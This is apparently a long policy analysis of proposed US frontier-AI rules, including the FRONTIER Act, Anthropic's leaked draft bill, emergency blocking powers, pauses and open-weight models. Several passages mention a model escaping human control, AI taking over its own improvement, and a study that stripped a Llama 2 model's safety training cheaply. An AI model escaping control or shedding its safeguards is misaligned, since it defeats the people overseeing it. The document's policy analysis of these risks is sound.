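Narayanan and Kapoor prefer an approach based on societal resilience. For example, a model asked to write a friendly email with an attachment can't distinguish an office worker from a thief, but the recipient's email provider can see that the sender has contacted 10,000 strangers in an hour. A filter there also stops messages written with a stolen model, a foreign model or no AI at all. Narayanan and Kapoor also support incident reporting and whistleblower protection, because defenders need to know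 what is going wrong. They think that if AI is a normal technology, the dangers of inequality, surveillance and damage to democracy deserve more attention than a takeover by superintelligence.

The June executive order partly follows this approach. It sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute repairs, and directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools.

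The argument's main weakness is that attackers can adopt AI faster than large organisations can. A hospital may need a year of meetings and training before it can use a new model well, while a criminal can start the same day. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that defenders also get better tools, and that finding a flaw before release helps the software's maker more than the attacker. That answer is good for well-funded software companies but weaker for a small water utility.

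Biological threats are harder still to defend against. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but US regulators did not authorise it until December. Air filtration and stockpiled masks could save many lives while people wait for a vaccine, but they would not stop an outbreak as completely as a software update removes a flaw.

Even people who favour restrictions need society to be resilient, because the best open-weight models trail commercial ones by only months. If a government blocks a dangerous commercial model, an open model may offer the same ability within a year, so the block mainly delays the danger. The value of that delay depends on how much hospitals, utilities and vaccine makers prepare in the meantime.

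### Faster approval for the drugs AI helps discover

Amodei wants stricter regulation of frontier models but worries that regulators will be too slow with the products AI helps create. His main example is drugs. A candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process in the US or the European Union, partly because regulators expect most candidates to fail.

If discovering a drug takes four years and approving it takes eight, patients wait twelve years. If AI cut discovery to one year, they would still wait nine, so making discovery four times as fast would shorten the total wait by only a quarter. The queue for approval may also get longer if AI leads to many more candidate drugs for regulators to review.

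Anthropic's chief executive wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI methods, so that regulators can use the methods as soon as they work. A model might predict whether a compound is poisonous, reducing the need for tests on several animal species. It might also select a dose, so that a trial can test fewer doses. In a "synthetic control arm", researchers compare patients who take a drug with a group constructed from existing data, so they can recruit fewer people to go without the drug.

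More effective drugs would speed up trials even without new rules. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the size of the effect, so a standard trial might need about 390 patients in each group to detect a small benefit, but only about 100 if the benefit were twice as large.

The riskiest proposal is wider use of surrogate endpoints, measurements such as tumour size that stand in for what patients care about, such as living longer. Trials that use them produce results sooner, but the results are sometimes misleading. In the 1980s, doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, expecting them to prevent deaths. In a large trial, patients on two of the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on a placebo. An AI model trained on earlier patients could repeat that kind of mistake and assign high confidence to its wrong prediction.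 Regulators could limit the danger by provisionally approving drugs tested on surrogate endpoints and withdrawing them if later trials failed to confirm the benefit.

A 30-day review of a frontier model adds about 1% to a seven- or eight-year drug approval process. Someone who mainly wants to save patients' lives therefore has much more to gain from reforming drug approval than from abolishing the review. Delay is a stronger objection to a long pause, or to reviews that repeatedly keep better models from the researchers who would use them.

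### Why benefits may depend on public trust

People also can't benefit from AI unless they are willing to use it and to let companies build it near them. Newsweek cites a Quinnipiac poll in which more than half of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In the same poll, 74% said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies, and 91% thought the US should establish safety guardrails.

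Self-driving cars show how one safety failure can delay a useful product. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a San Francisco pedestrian who had been hit by another car. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because officials said the company had misrepresented the car's safety. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. Waymo, a competitor, kept operating and expanded, so the public and regulators could tell the companies apart. They may find that harder with AI models, whose failures most people can't see or compare.

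Amodei thinks people are worried about real risks, and he regards their concern as democratic accountability working properly. He therefore rejects the view of some in the industry that AI needs better marketing. He also sees hostility to data centres largely as an outlet for broader economic fears. If he is right, cheaper electricity alone won't make AI popular. In Congress, two Democrats and a Republican are launching a House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. One of them, George Whitesides, argues that safe and controllable AI is "the only path to unlocking its full promise".

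The 91% figure is little help in working out which law people want, because the same respondent might support the guardrails that Trump and Cato accept or the mandatory standards that Cantwell wants. The finding on trust is harder for AI companies to dismiss. If three-quarters of the public distrust the people who run these companies, those people can't reassure the public by announcing that their own tests went well.

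## How much risk justifies stopping a model

Legislators who agree that catastrophes matter most still have to decide how likely one must be before a government stops a useful model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, licensed evaluators would judge whether the largest developers had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The evaluators would have to consider the probability and size of both the benefits and the catastrophes.

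### A worked example

Suppose a model would bring $40 billion in benefits over the year before a better one replaces it, but might help someone start a pandemic that kills a million people. To compare the two, an evaluator needs to put a money value on the deaths. US agencies already do this when they decide, for example, whether a safer road is worth its cost. The Department of Transportation's figure for 2023 was $13.2 million per death prevented, based on what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $132 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.2 million to prevent one expected death.

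At $13 million each, a million deaths would cost $13 trillion. Multiplying that by the probability of the pandemic gives the expected loss.

| Chance of the pandemic | Expected loss | Does the model pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1.3 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | $13 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 325 | $40 billion | Break-even |
| 1 in 100 | $130 billion | No |

The $13 trillion is probably too low. Agencies designed their figure for small, separate risks, but a million deaths in one pandemic would also overwhelm hospitals and shut businesses. If the true cost were twice as high, the break-even probability would fall to 1 in 650.

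### Measuring the probability

To apply the test to this model, an evaluator would have to tell a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 100 chance, which nobody can yet do reliably. To be 95% confident from past releases that the risk per release is below 1 in 1,000, the evaluator would need about 3,000 releases of comparable models without a catastrophe. Developers have released far fewer frontier models, and the early ones were too weak to reveal much about the latest.

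Evaluators therefore have to combine several estimates, which might be the chances that a capable group attempts an attack, that the model gives it crucial help, that the safeguards fail, and that the attack then works. Suppose their best guesses multiply to 1 in 300, but each guess could easily be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, but the combined estimate could still be about nine times too high or too low. The probability could then plausibly range from 1 in 2,700 to 1 in 33, and the expected loss from about $5 billion to about $390 billion.

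Asking experts doesn't narrow the range much. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while forecasters with strong track records put it at 0.38%. The two groups discussed their reasons for months, but their estimates barely converged.

Uncertainty like this counts against a model. If an evaluator thinks probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 are equally likely, the average is 0.55% and the expected loss is about $72 billion, so the model fails. It passes only if the evaluator is at least 77% confident in the lower figure. This gives a developer a good reason to pay for research that reduces the uncertainty, but also a reason to prefer an optimistic evaluator.

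To discourage optimistic evaluations, the bill would revoke an evaluator's licence if models the evaluator had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless the evaluator had warned about the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But without a disaster, officials would struggle to prove that an evaluator was wrong, because they would have to measure the same probability the evaluator did.

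Even clearly failing the benefit-risk test might not keep a model off the market. The evaluator would recommend corrective action, the developer would have 14 days to respond, and the evaluator would then give an opinion on the response. The developer would also have to publish a redacted version of the evaluator's report. The government could fine a developer for skipping these steps or misleading officials, but the bill does not list failing the test as a violation. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security might be able to close this gap by requiring every safety framework to include a commitment to pass the test, since the bill penalises developers that break their own frameworks.

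### Who benefits, and what rivals would do

The bill does not specify whose benefits count. Suppose $30 billion of the $40 billion goes to the developer's shareholders and the rest to its customers. The people who might die in the pandemic could live anywhere, and most would have received none of the benefit. The developer could not compensate their families for a $13 trillion loss, so the total would not show that risk had shifted from investors to strangers.

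Now suppose the whole $40 billion comes from medical advances that save about 3,100 lives. If the chance of the pandemic is 1 in 1,000, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths, so releasing the model would save more lives on average than it would take. This makes the case for release much stronger, although the totals are the same as before.

The test also counts nearly all benefits but only some harms. Fraud spread over thousands of incidents is not a catastrophic risk under the bill, so $60 billion of fraud losses would not count unless the evaluator subtracted them from the benefits. A model could therefore pass even if society would be better off without it.

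The calculation is harder when rival companies have similar models. Suppose five such models would together bring $100 billion in benefits and a 1% chance of the pandemic. If four are already on sale, the fifth might add only $10 billion in benefits, because most of its customers could use another model. It might also raise the chance of the pandemic by only 0.05 percentage points, an expected loss of $6.5 billion. Each company could therefore truthfully argue that blocking its model alone would do more harm than good, even though blocking all five would prevent an expected loss of $130 billion while forgoing $100 billion in benefits.

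A regulator that considers one model at a time could therefore approve all five and leave everyone worse off. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this mistake, since it doesn't excuse a model for providing what a competitor's model already provides. But the bill doesn't specify whether an evaluator should count benefits that customers could get from a rival. Counting all of a model's benefits but only the risk it adds would favour release.

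### Other ways to set the limit

A fixed ceiling would forbid any model whose risk exceeded a set level. Aviation regulators, for example, require any failure that would destroy an airliner to be extremely improbable, which for large aircraft usually means a chance of less than one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can support such a claim by testing parts thousands of times and combining the failure rates. Evaluators can't do the same for a would-be terrorist who has never tried to build a weapon. A ceiling also ignores a model's benefits, so it would block one that could save 100,000 lives if its risk were slightly over the limit.

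A margin of safety allows for error by requiring benefits to exceed the expected loss several times over. With a tenfold margin, the example model would need $130 billion in benefits at a 1 in 1,000 risk. Regulators can also apply a margin to a model's abilities, which are easier to test. If biologists think the danger becomes serious when half of novices can complete a set of laboratory tasks with a model's help, a rule could require stronger safeguards once a quarter of them can. This avoids having to estimate the chance of a pandemic, though someone still has to choose the tasks and the margin.

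A test of added risk compares what people can do with the model to what they could already do without it. This prevents regulators from blocking a model for repeating what is already in textbooks. The choice of baseline matters a lot, because if each release may raise the risk by 10% over the previous one, 25 releases can multiply it almost elevenfold without breaking the rule. Measuring against a world without frontier models, as the FRONTIER Act nearly does, avoids this compounding.

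The last approach is precaution, which in its strong form requires developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. This suits irreversible decisions, such as publishing a model's weights, because waiting preserves the option to release later. But no developer can prove that a general-purpose model will never contribute to a disaster. Delaying a medical model can also lead to deaths, so a rule against any serious risk would forbid both releasing the model and withholding it.

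| Rule | The model at 1 in 1,000 | The model at 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh expected loss | Passes | Fails |
| Ceiling of 1 in 10,000 | Fails | Fails |
| Tenfold margin of safety | Fails | Fails |
| Added risk | Depends on how much of the risk already exists | Depends on how much of the risk already exists |
| Strong precaution | Waits until the developer shows it is safe | Waits until the developer shows it is safe |

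The margin based on abilities looks the most practical for a first law. The benefit-risk comparison still helps show which assumptions matter, but it looks more precise than it is if the verdict depends on a probability that could be wrong by a factor of nine.

### Who can block a model, and how fast

The FRONTIER Act uses a different standard for emergencies. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model if they found an "imminent catastrophic risk", without weighing the model's benefits. A provisional order could take effect immediately and last up to 45 days. The Secretary would have to hear from the developer first, unless there were no time.

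The developer could request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. To keep the model blocked after that, the Secretary would need to issue a final order, which would last 90 days and which the Secretary could renew with a new finding. Except for constitutional claims, courts could review only final orders, and they could overturn one only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. An order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs.

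Anthropic's published framework calls for authority to block models, but the company circulated a draft bill in Congress that would make blocking a model much harder. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). It could win only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, met the usual casualty or damage threshold, and came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape.

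Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models on catastrophic-risk grounds, so Calvin thought it would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is now.

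Critics also disliked the evaluators' role. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Hashim did consider the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research an improvement on the FRONTIER Act.

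Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded over the weekend after the leak in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He promised to revise the language on overriding state law, and to make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. He promised only more discussion of the blocking power. He said it needed protection against abuse, but the bar could not be "so high that the power never gets used". He thought it was probably time to reconsider the damage thresholds, which came from California law.

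Cimino also said the draft would not replace the government's export controls or other national security powers. This is hard to reconcile with Stanciuc's account that no other agency or official could suspend a model. In December, Dario Amodei said he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

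Cimino compared the court procedure to the ones for urgent workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz replied that those hazards are ordinary, while some mistakes with frontier AI would be permanent. He wants the government to take a model down first and argue afterwards, as it did informally with Fable 5. He also pointed out that under workplace safety law a court can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer.

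The worked example supports acting first, at least for short orders. A mistaken 45-day block would cost about $5 billion in lost benefits, while a mistaken refusal to block could allow a $13 trillion catastrophe. The case for acting first is weaker if officials use the power often or for political reasons. A sensible procedure would allow an immediate order but require a judge to review it within days. The FRONTIER Act allows the immediate order, but a developer could wait more than a month for a court to consider the evidence.

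### The Senate draft and the SAFE AI Act

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block certain AI models it judged unsafe and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would also impose a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. When Stan's report appeared in September, the negotiators had not published any text or settled how much power the government would have. They were also considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

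A duty of care could require safeguards that the FRONTIER Act's benefit-risk test does not. At a 1 in 1,000 risk, the example model passes that test. But suppose a $2 billion safeguard would halve the risk, reducing the expected loss by $6.5 billion. A careful developer would pay for it, and a court could reasonably find that a developer that refused had broken its duty. The duty is less useful if a model remains very dangerous after its developer has taken every reasonable precaution, unless the court counts withholding the model as one of those precautions.

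On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and include emergency authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). States could adopt stronger protections. The sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, are still consulting experts on the bill's wording.

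### A dangerous model without an imminent attack

Whether harm is imminent is a poor test for stopping a model. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model could guide a trained biologist through most of the work of making a pandemic virus, and that users can get past its safeguards. Nobody knows of a planned attack, and the evaluator puts the chance of one succeeding within a year at 1 in 100. A biologist might get the instructions in March and release the virus in October. If officials waited for evidence of a plot, they might block the model after it had already helped the attacker.

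The FRONTIER Act may be broader than it sounds, because it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster, so the Secretary could argue that a model's risk is already present even if an attack is years away. A developer would reply that this reading makes "imminent" almost meaningless. Congress could settle the question by saying whether "imminent" refers to the risk or to the harm.

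| Proposal | What would probably happen to this model |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | It would fail the benefit-risk test, and the evaluator would recommend fixes. The Secretary could block it only under the broad reading of "imminent". |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | It would stay available, because Commerce could not show a court that the danger was imminent. |
| Senate draft | The developer would have to take reasonable precautions. The government might be able to block the model, depending on how the final text defines "unsafe". |
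| SAFE AI Act outline | The safety requirements would apply, but the emergency power probably would not. States could impose stricter rules. |

The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That limit does not apply to dangers that are not imminent. Oddly, officials who could not use the emergency power on this model might still be able to use export controls, without the deadlines and hearings that the bill requires in an emergency.

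Dropping the imminence requirement would let officials block almost any highly capable model, since a small chance of a very large disaster is nearly always foreseeable. Aviation regulation offers a middle course. When the US aviation regulator finds an unsafe condition that other aircraft of the same design are likely to share, it can order airlines to fix the problem by a deadline without immediately grounding every plane. An AI regulator could similarly give a developer 30 days to repair its safeguards, limit biology questions to verified researchers in the meantime, and withdraw the model if the repair failed.

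Binding standards would also help with dangers that are not imminent, because developers would have to meet them whether or not anyone was planning an attack. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and more than a dozen other organisations asked the Senate for mandatory standards set by the government instead of by AI companies, and for compulsory independent evaluations before companies deploy models internally or externally (ARI, 2026). A standard could, for example, specify how often a model's safeguards must withstand expert attempts to defeat them. Evaluators can measure that rate much more easily than they can estimate the chance of a pandemic.

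### Pausing development or banning superintelligence

Some legislators think judging models one at a time is the wrong approach. On September 23, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled legislation that would permanently ban superintelligence, usually understood as AI that far surpasses people at almost all mental work. The bill would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Sanders has since also called for a pause on advanced AI. Newsweek reports that Senator Elissa Slotkin wants a pause too, along with a joint congressional committee on AI safety modelled on the one that oversaw nuclear technology from 1946.

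A pause would temporarily stop or slow the training of more capable models, while a ban would prohibit a particular kind of system. Supporters of both argue that trial and error isn't a safe way to build something that might permanently escape human control. Companies and regulators usually improve safety after accidents, but nobody could correct the mistake after a bad enough accident. Competition also discourages any one company from stopping, so only a rule that binds all of them would work. Supporters think there is little time left to write such a rule. Hashim notes that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, recently said AI might fully take over its own improvement next year.

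The case for a pause depends heavily on how bad the worst outcome could be. Suppose a one-year pause delayed medical progress that would have saved 500,000 lives. If the worst outcome were a pandemic that killed a million people, the pause would have to reduce its probability by 50 percentage points to prevent as many deaths as it caused. If the worst outcome were the death of all eight billion people, a reduction of about 1 in 16,000 would be enough. People who take extinction seriously can therefore support a pause even if they think extinction is unlikely, while people who expect only smaller disasters will usually think a pause would do more harm than good.

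The main reply is that a pause in one country might not reduce the risk at all, because Chinese companies could continue. Amodei would therefore accept only a verifiable global pause. Verification would be easiest for the largest training runs, which need huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. As algorithms improved, smaller runs would become more capable, so inspectors would have to keep looking for smaller, less visible sites.

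Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert, told Newsweek that it was unclear whether the federal government had any legal mechanism to pause the whole industry. She thought restraints might be more targeted, using product liability and stronger export controls. Her legal doubt is a strong objection to a pause by executive order but a weak one to Sanders's bill, since Congress can create powers that officials lack.

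A permanent ban is harder to defend than a temporary one because it would give up the benefits of superintelligence even if researchers later found a reliable way to control it. A statement that the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025 called for a prohibition until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be safe. This would let new evidence change the policy, though people could disagree for years about whether scientists had reached a consensus.

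Any ban also needs a test for when a model is too close to superintelligence. A compute limit would go out of date as algorithms improved. A capability limit would match the danger more closely, and could forbid further training once a model can do most of its developer's research without human help. To enforce it, inspectors would need access to models that companies use only internally.

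## Whether safety rules concentrate power or check it

Some critics think frontier AI rules would concentrate power. They argue that officials who can stop a dangerous model can also threaten the company that makes it, that compliance costs protect large companies from small ones, and that limits on open-weight models leave the best AI with a few owners. Supporters reply that AI companies and presidents already have a great deal of power, and that law is the usual way to check it.

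### Compliance costs and small companies

Writing a safety framework takes about as much work for a company with a thousand customers as for one with a hundred million, so the cost is a bigger burden for small companies. If the FRONTIER Act's framework, annual audit and reports cost $10 million a year, a developer that had just reached the bill's lower spending threshold of $1 billion over three years would pay about 3% of its annual AI spending. A developer that spends $30 billion a year would pay about 0.1%, even if the licensed evaluator that the largest developers need cost another $20 million.

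The bill's thresholds spare most small companies these costs. A developer below the lower spending test doesn't need a framework or an audit, and only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue need a licensed evaluator. Even the basic reporting duties apply only once a training run reaches 10²⁶ operations. If a rented Nvidia H100 chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour, a run of that size costs about $210 million, so a startup is unlikely to cross the threshold by accident.

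The June draft of the bill put its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The introduced version lowered the revenue test to $50 million and added the spending test, so it covers well-funded challengers as well as established companies. This burdens new competitors, though a laboratory that can raise $1 billion can probably afford an audit. Because evaluators are scarce, waiting for one might harm the laboratory more than the fee. The Institute for Security and Technology calls the audits and pre-release tests in OpenAI's June blueprint a "tollbooth" for startups entering the frontier, and notes that the blueprint doesn't settle where the threshold would be or who would pay.

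Rules on how people use AI could do more harm to small businesses because they apply to far more of those businesses. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that such rules also burden developers, since customers facing higher compliance costs may decide not to adopt AI. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that a company starting from scratch would spend €193,000 to €330,000 on the quality management system that the proposed AI Act required for high-risk products. That amount is minor for a large bank but might equal several salaries at a ten-person company.

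Exempting small suppliers from a rule may not fully protect them. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites around the time Europe's data protection law took effect in 2018. Within a week, the sites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. A hospital might similarly prefer an AI company with an audited safety record, even if the law exempts a smaller competitor from the audit.

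The complaint about costs is therefore fairly weak against the FRONTIER Act and stronger against broad rules on AI use.

### The conflict over open-weight models

People who download an open-weight model can change it, and can keep using it if its developer raises prices, goes bankrupt or falls out with their government. Researchers can study its internals without asking permission. The Institute for Law & AI adds that a decentralised industry has more people looking for faults, and that an error by one of many developers is likely to do less damage than an error by a dominant one.

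Open weights give criminals the same freedom. A company that sells access to its model can ban a user who asks for help with a virus, but the developer of an open-weight model never sees the request. Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 while keeping its general abilities. If someone discovers a dangerous ability after release, the developer cannot delete the copies that others have downloaded.

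Open weights also spread power less widely than it might seem. A model with one trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so just holding it in memory requires at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most hospitals and universities would have to rent those chips from a cloud company. But they could take the same model to another cloud company if the first one cut them off, which customers of a closed model often can't do.

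A law can treat different abilities differently. The case for withholding weights is strongest when a model gives substantial help with pathogens, because one user could start an epidemic. For hacking, a delay might be enough. If a developer gives defenders access six months before it publishes the weights, software companies can fix many of the flaws the model finds before attackers get an unrestricted copy. Most other abilities give regulators little reason to interfere.

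The FRONTIER Act takes a small step in this direction. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, publishing the weights of an existing model can count as a "substantial modification". The developer would then not need anyone's approval, but it would have to publish a new report no later than the release, including any risk assessments made under its safety framework.

An emergency order could stop the release beforehand. Afterwards, it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, not a stranger who had already downloaded the model. The bill's incident reporting would also work poorly, because developers can't report misuse they don't know about.

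### What a national rule can still control

Developers in several countries now publish the weights of capable models, which limits what any one government can achieve. In the United States, Meta has published the weights of its Llama models, and OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. Mistral in Paris and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China have published the weights of many of their models.

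A US law could make Meta or OpenAI assess an open-weight model before releasing it, if the model was large enough to be covered. It could set conditions on Mistral's American business, though the EU has more influence over the company. A Chinese developer with no staff or assets in the US could ignore a fine. If American rules stopped only American developers, many Americans who wanted an open-weight model would use a Chinese one. The rules would then shift power from American companies to Chinese ones, and the capability they were meant to restrict would still be available.

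National rules have more effect on the most advanced abilities. If American companies develop a dangerous ability first, the US can keep the weights private until developers elsewhere catch up, which might currently take some months. Once a foreign developer publishes a similar model, the government can still ban its own agencies and domestic cloud companies from running it. That would mostly affect people who obey the law, because a criminal could use private computers or a foreign cloud. Chip export controls work earlier, by making the next foreign model harder to train.

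A national limit on open weights therefore mainly buys time, and a longer restriction would need agreement among the countries that train such models.

### How officials could misuse a power to block models

The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 shows why critics worry about political abuse. The US government's order covered both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and applied even to foreign nationals inside the US, so Anthropic shut off both models for every customer, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

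Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that officials probably relied on a 2018 export control law. The law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for activities that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but never one this broad. The department did not publish the order or its reasons.

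Anthropic said the government was concerned about a way to bypass the models' safeguards, and that the weakness was minor and common to other companies' models. If that is right, officials singled out a company that was already fighting the Pentagon in court. But they may have had evidence of something worse, and outsiders can't tell whether the order was a reasonable precaution or retaliation without seeing the government's evidence. Officials lifted the order on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

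The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes two ways a president could abuse such secrecy. The White House could name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to new models before an election, and deny the Democrats the same access. Or it could hold back one company's model while approving a model from a competitor, perhaps a company in which the president's family had invested. Both cases are hypothetical, and the Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

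### Which abuses the proposed safeguards would stop

Anthropic suggests several safeguards in its June framework, which a legislature could combine.

| Safeguard | Abuse it would stop | Abuse it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agency has to sue to restrict a model | A secret order whose reasons no judge ever examines | Damage from a temporary order before the court rules |
| The agency can act only on listed violations | An official inventing or exaggerating a danger | An official pressing an evaluator to find a violation |
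| Models with equivalent capabilities face the same standard | Blocking one company for a weakness its competitors share | Going easy on a favoured company |
| Developers get fast court review | Blocking a model for months on weak grounds | Threats that never become formal orders |

The listed violations cover missing reports or evaluations, an evaluator who is unqualified or has a conflict of interest, and an evaluation with too little time or access. The agency could also act if the developer or its evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, but not on its own view of the risk. This limit protects a company from a hostile official, but it could also keep the agency from acting against a dangerous model if the evaluator missed the danger. A legislature could add an exception for intelligence about a planned attack and require a judge to approve its use within days, though that would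 give officials back some discretion.

The equal treatment rule would probably have helped Anthropic most in June, because the company could have asked a court why other models with the same weakness stayed on sale. It would do less against favouritism. The framework lets a developer challenge penalties against itself, but a company treated leniently has no reason to sue, and its competitors may not find out. Publishing any decision not to act, with secrets removed, would make favouritism easier to notice.

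Fast review matters because a company can lose revenue while it waits for a ruling, even if it eventually wins. If a model earns $50 million a day, an 18-day block like the one in June would cost its developer $900 million. Anthropic says the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). More than six months passed between that decision and the appeals court's ruling.

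The FRONTIER Act has some safeguards. The Secretary of Commerce would have to send every emergency order to congressional committees within three days, publish final orders, and lift an order once the developer met its stated conditions. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. But the Secretary wouldn't have to publish provisional orders, which can last 45 days. The Secretary, whom the president can fire at will, could also act without the agreement of the bill's AI security official. The AI Kill Switch Act, another bill from the same week, offers less protection. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown with no time limit after certain incidents, and a company would appeal to the same Secretary.

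Officials can also punish a company without using a frontier law. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could sue if officials used another law to restrict its model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but officials could avoid the suit by giving a different reason for the restriction. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override to apply whichever law officials use. That would cover more cases, though it would not stop a government from quietly giving its contracts to another company.

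### Who shaped the proposals

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The Institute for Law & AI cites legal scholar Tim Wu's argument that highly concentrated industries gain enough lobbying power to capture their regulators. Frontier AI has only a few major companies, and they employ many of the people who understand the technology. OpenAI and Anthropic both published detailed proposals in June 2026, a month before the FRONTIER Act was introduced.

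| | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the government stop a release? | No, its evaluators could only recommend changes | Yes, through one of several possible procedures | Yes, if the catastrophic risk was imminent |
| Who would evaluate models? | A federal centre, plus certified private assessors | Independent evaluators, perhaps assigned by the government | Licensed evaluators that the largest developers hire |
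| What would happen to state frontier laws? | Federal law would override them | Federal law would override parts of them, but only if it was at least as strong | Federal law would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting |

The Institute for Security and Technology is especially worried about OpenAI's proposal that the federal centre develop its tests in collaboration with AI companies. Whoever defines the benchmark for recursive self-improvement also decides what counts as dangerous, so companies could shape regulation even if the law itself were neutral. OpenAI's blueprint would also let a developer release its model if the centre missed its deadline, so a centre too underfunded to meet its deadlines would approve models by default.

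Anthropic's leaked draft bill is the clearest evidence of a company seeking weaker rules in private than in public. The company's published framework suggests licensing evaluators, but the draft would have let evaluators certify themselves. Anthropic promised revisions after the leak, so critics had some influence once they could read the draft.

Private evaluators also have supporters outside the large AI companies. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, praised the FRONTIER Act for creating a competitive market for such verification. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers licensed evaluators to detailed technical standards in law because evaluators can adapt as AI changes. But the idea also came partly from industry. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) traces one version to a 2023 proposal by Gillian Hadfield and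 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, for competing private regulators licensed by the government.

The FRONTIER Act includes the blocking power that OpenAI left out and stricter incident reporting than Anthropic proposed, so it is not simply what the companies requested. Representative Scott Peters, a cosponsor, credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with helping to improve the earlier draft, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The better reason to worry about capture is that the companies would help design the tests and choose the people who carry them out.

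### Evaluators paid by the companies they test

Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would choose and pay their own evaluators. To get a licence, an evaluator would have to show it was independent of the AI industry, and a federal watchdog would report every year on whether the evaluators really were. But a developer that disliked a critical report could hire a different evaluator next time. In a market with about five frontier developers, an evaluator with two equally large clients would lose half its income if one of them left.

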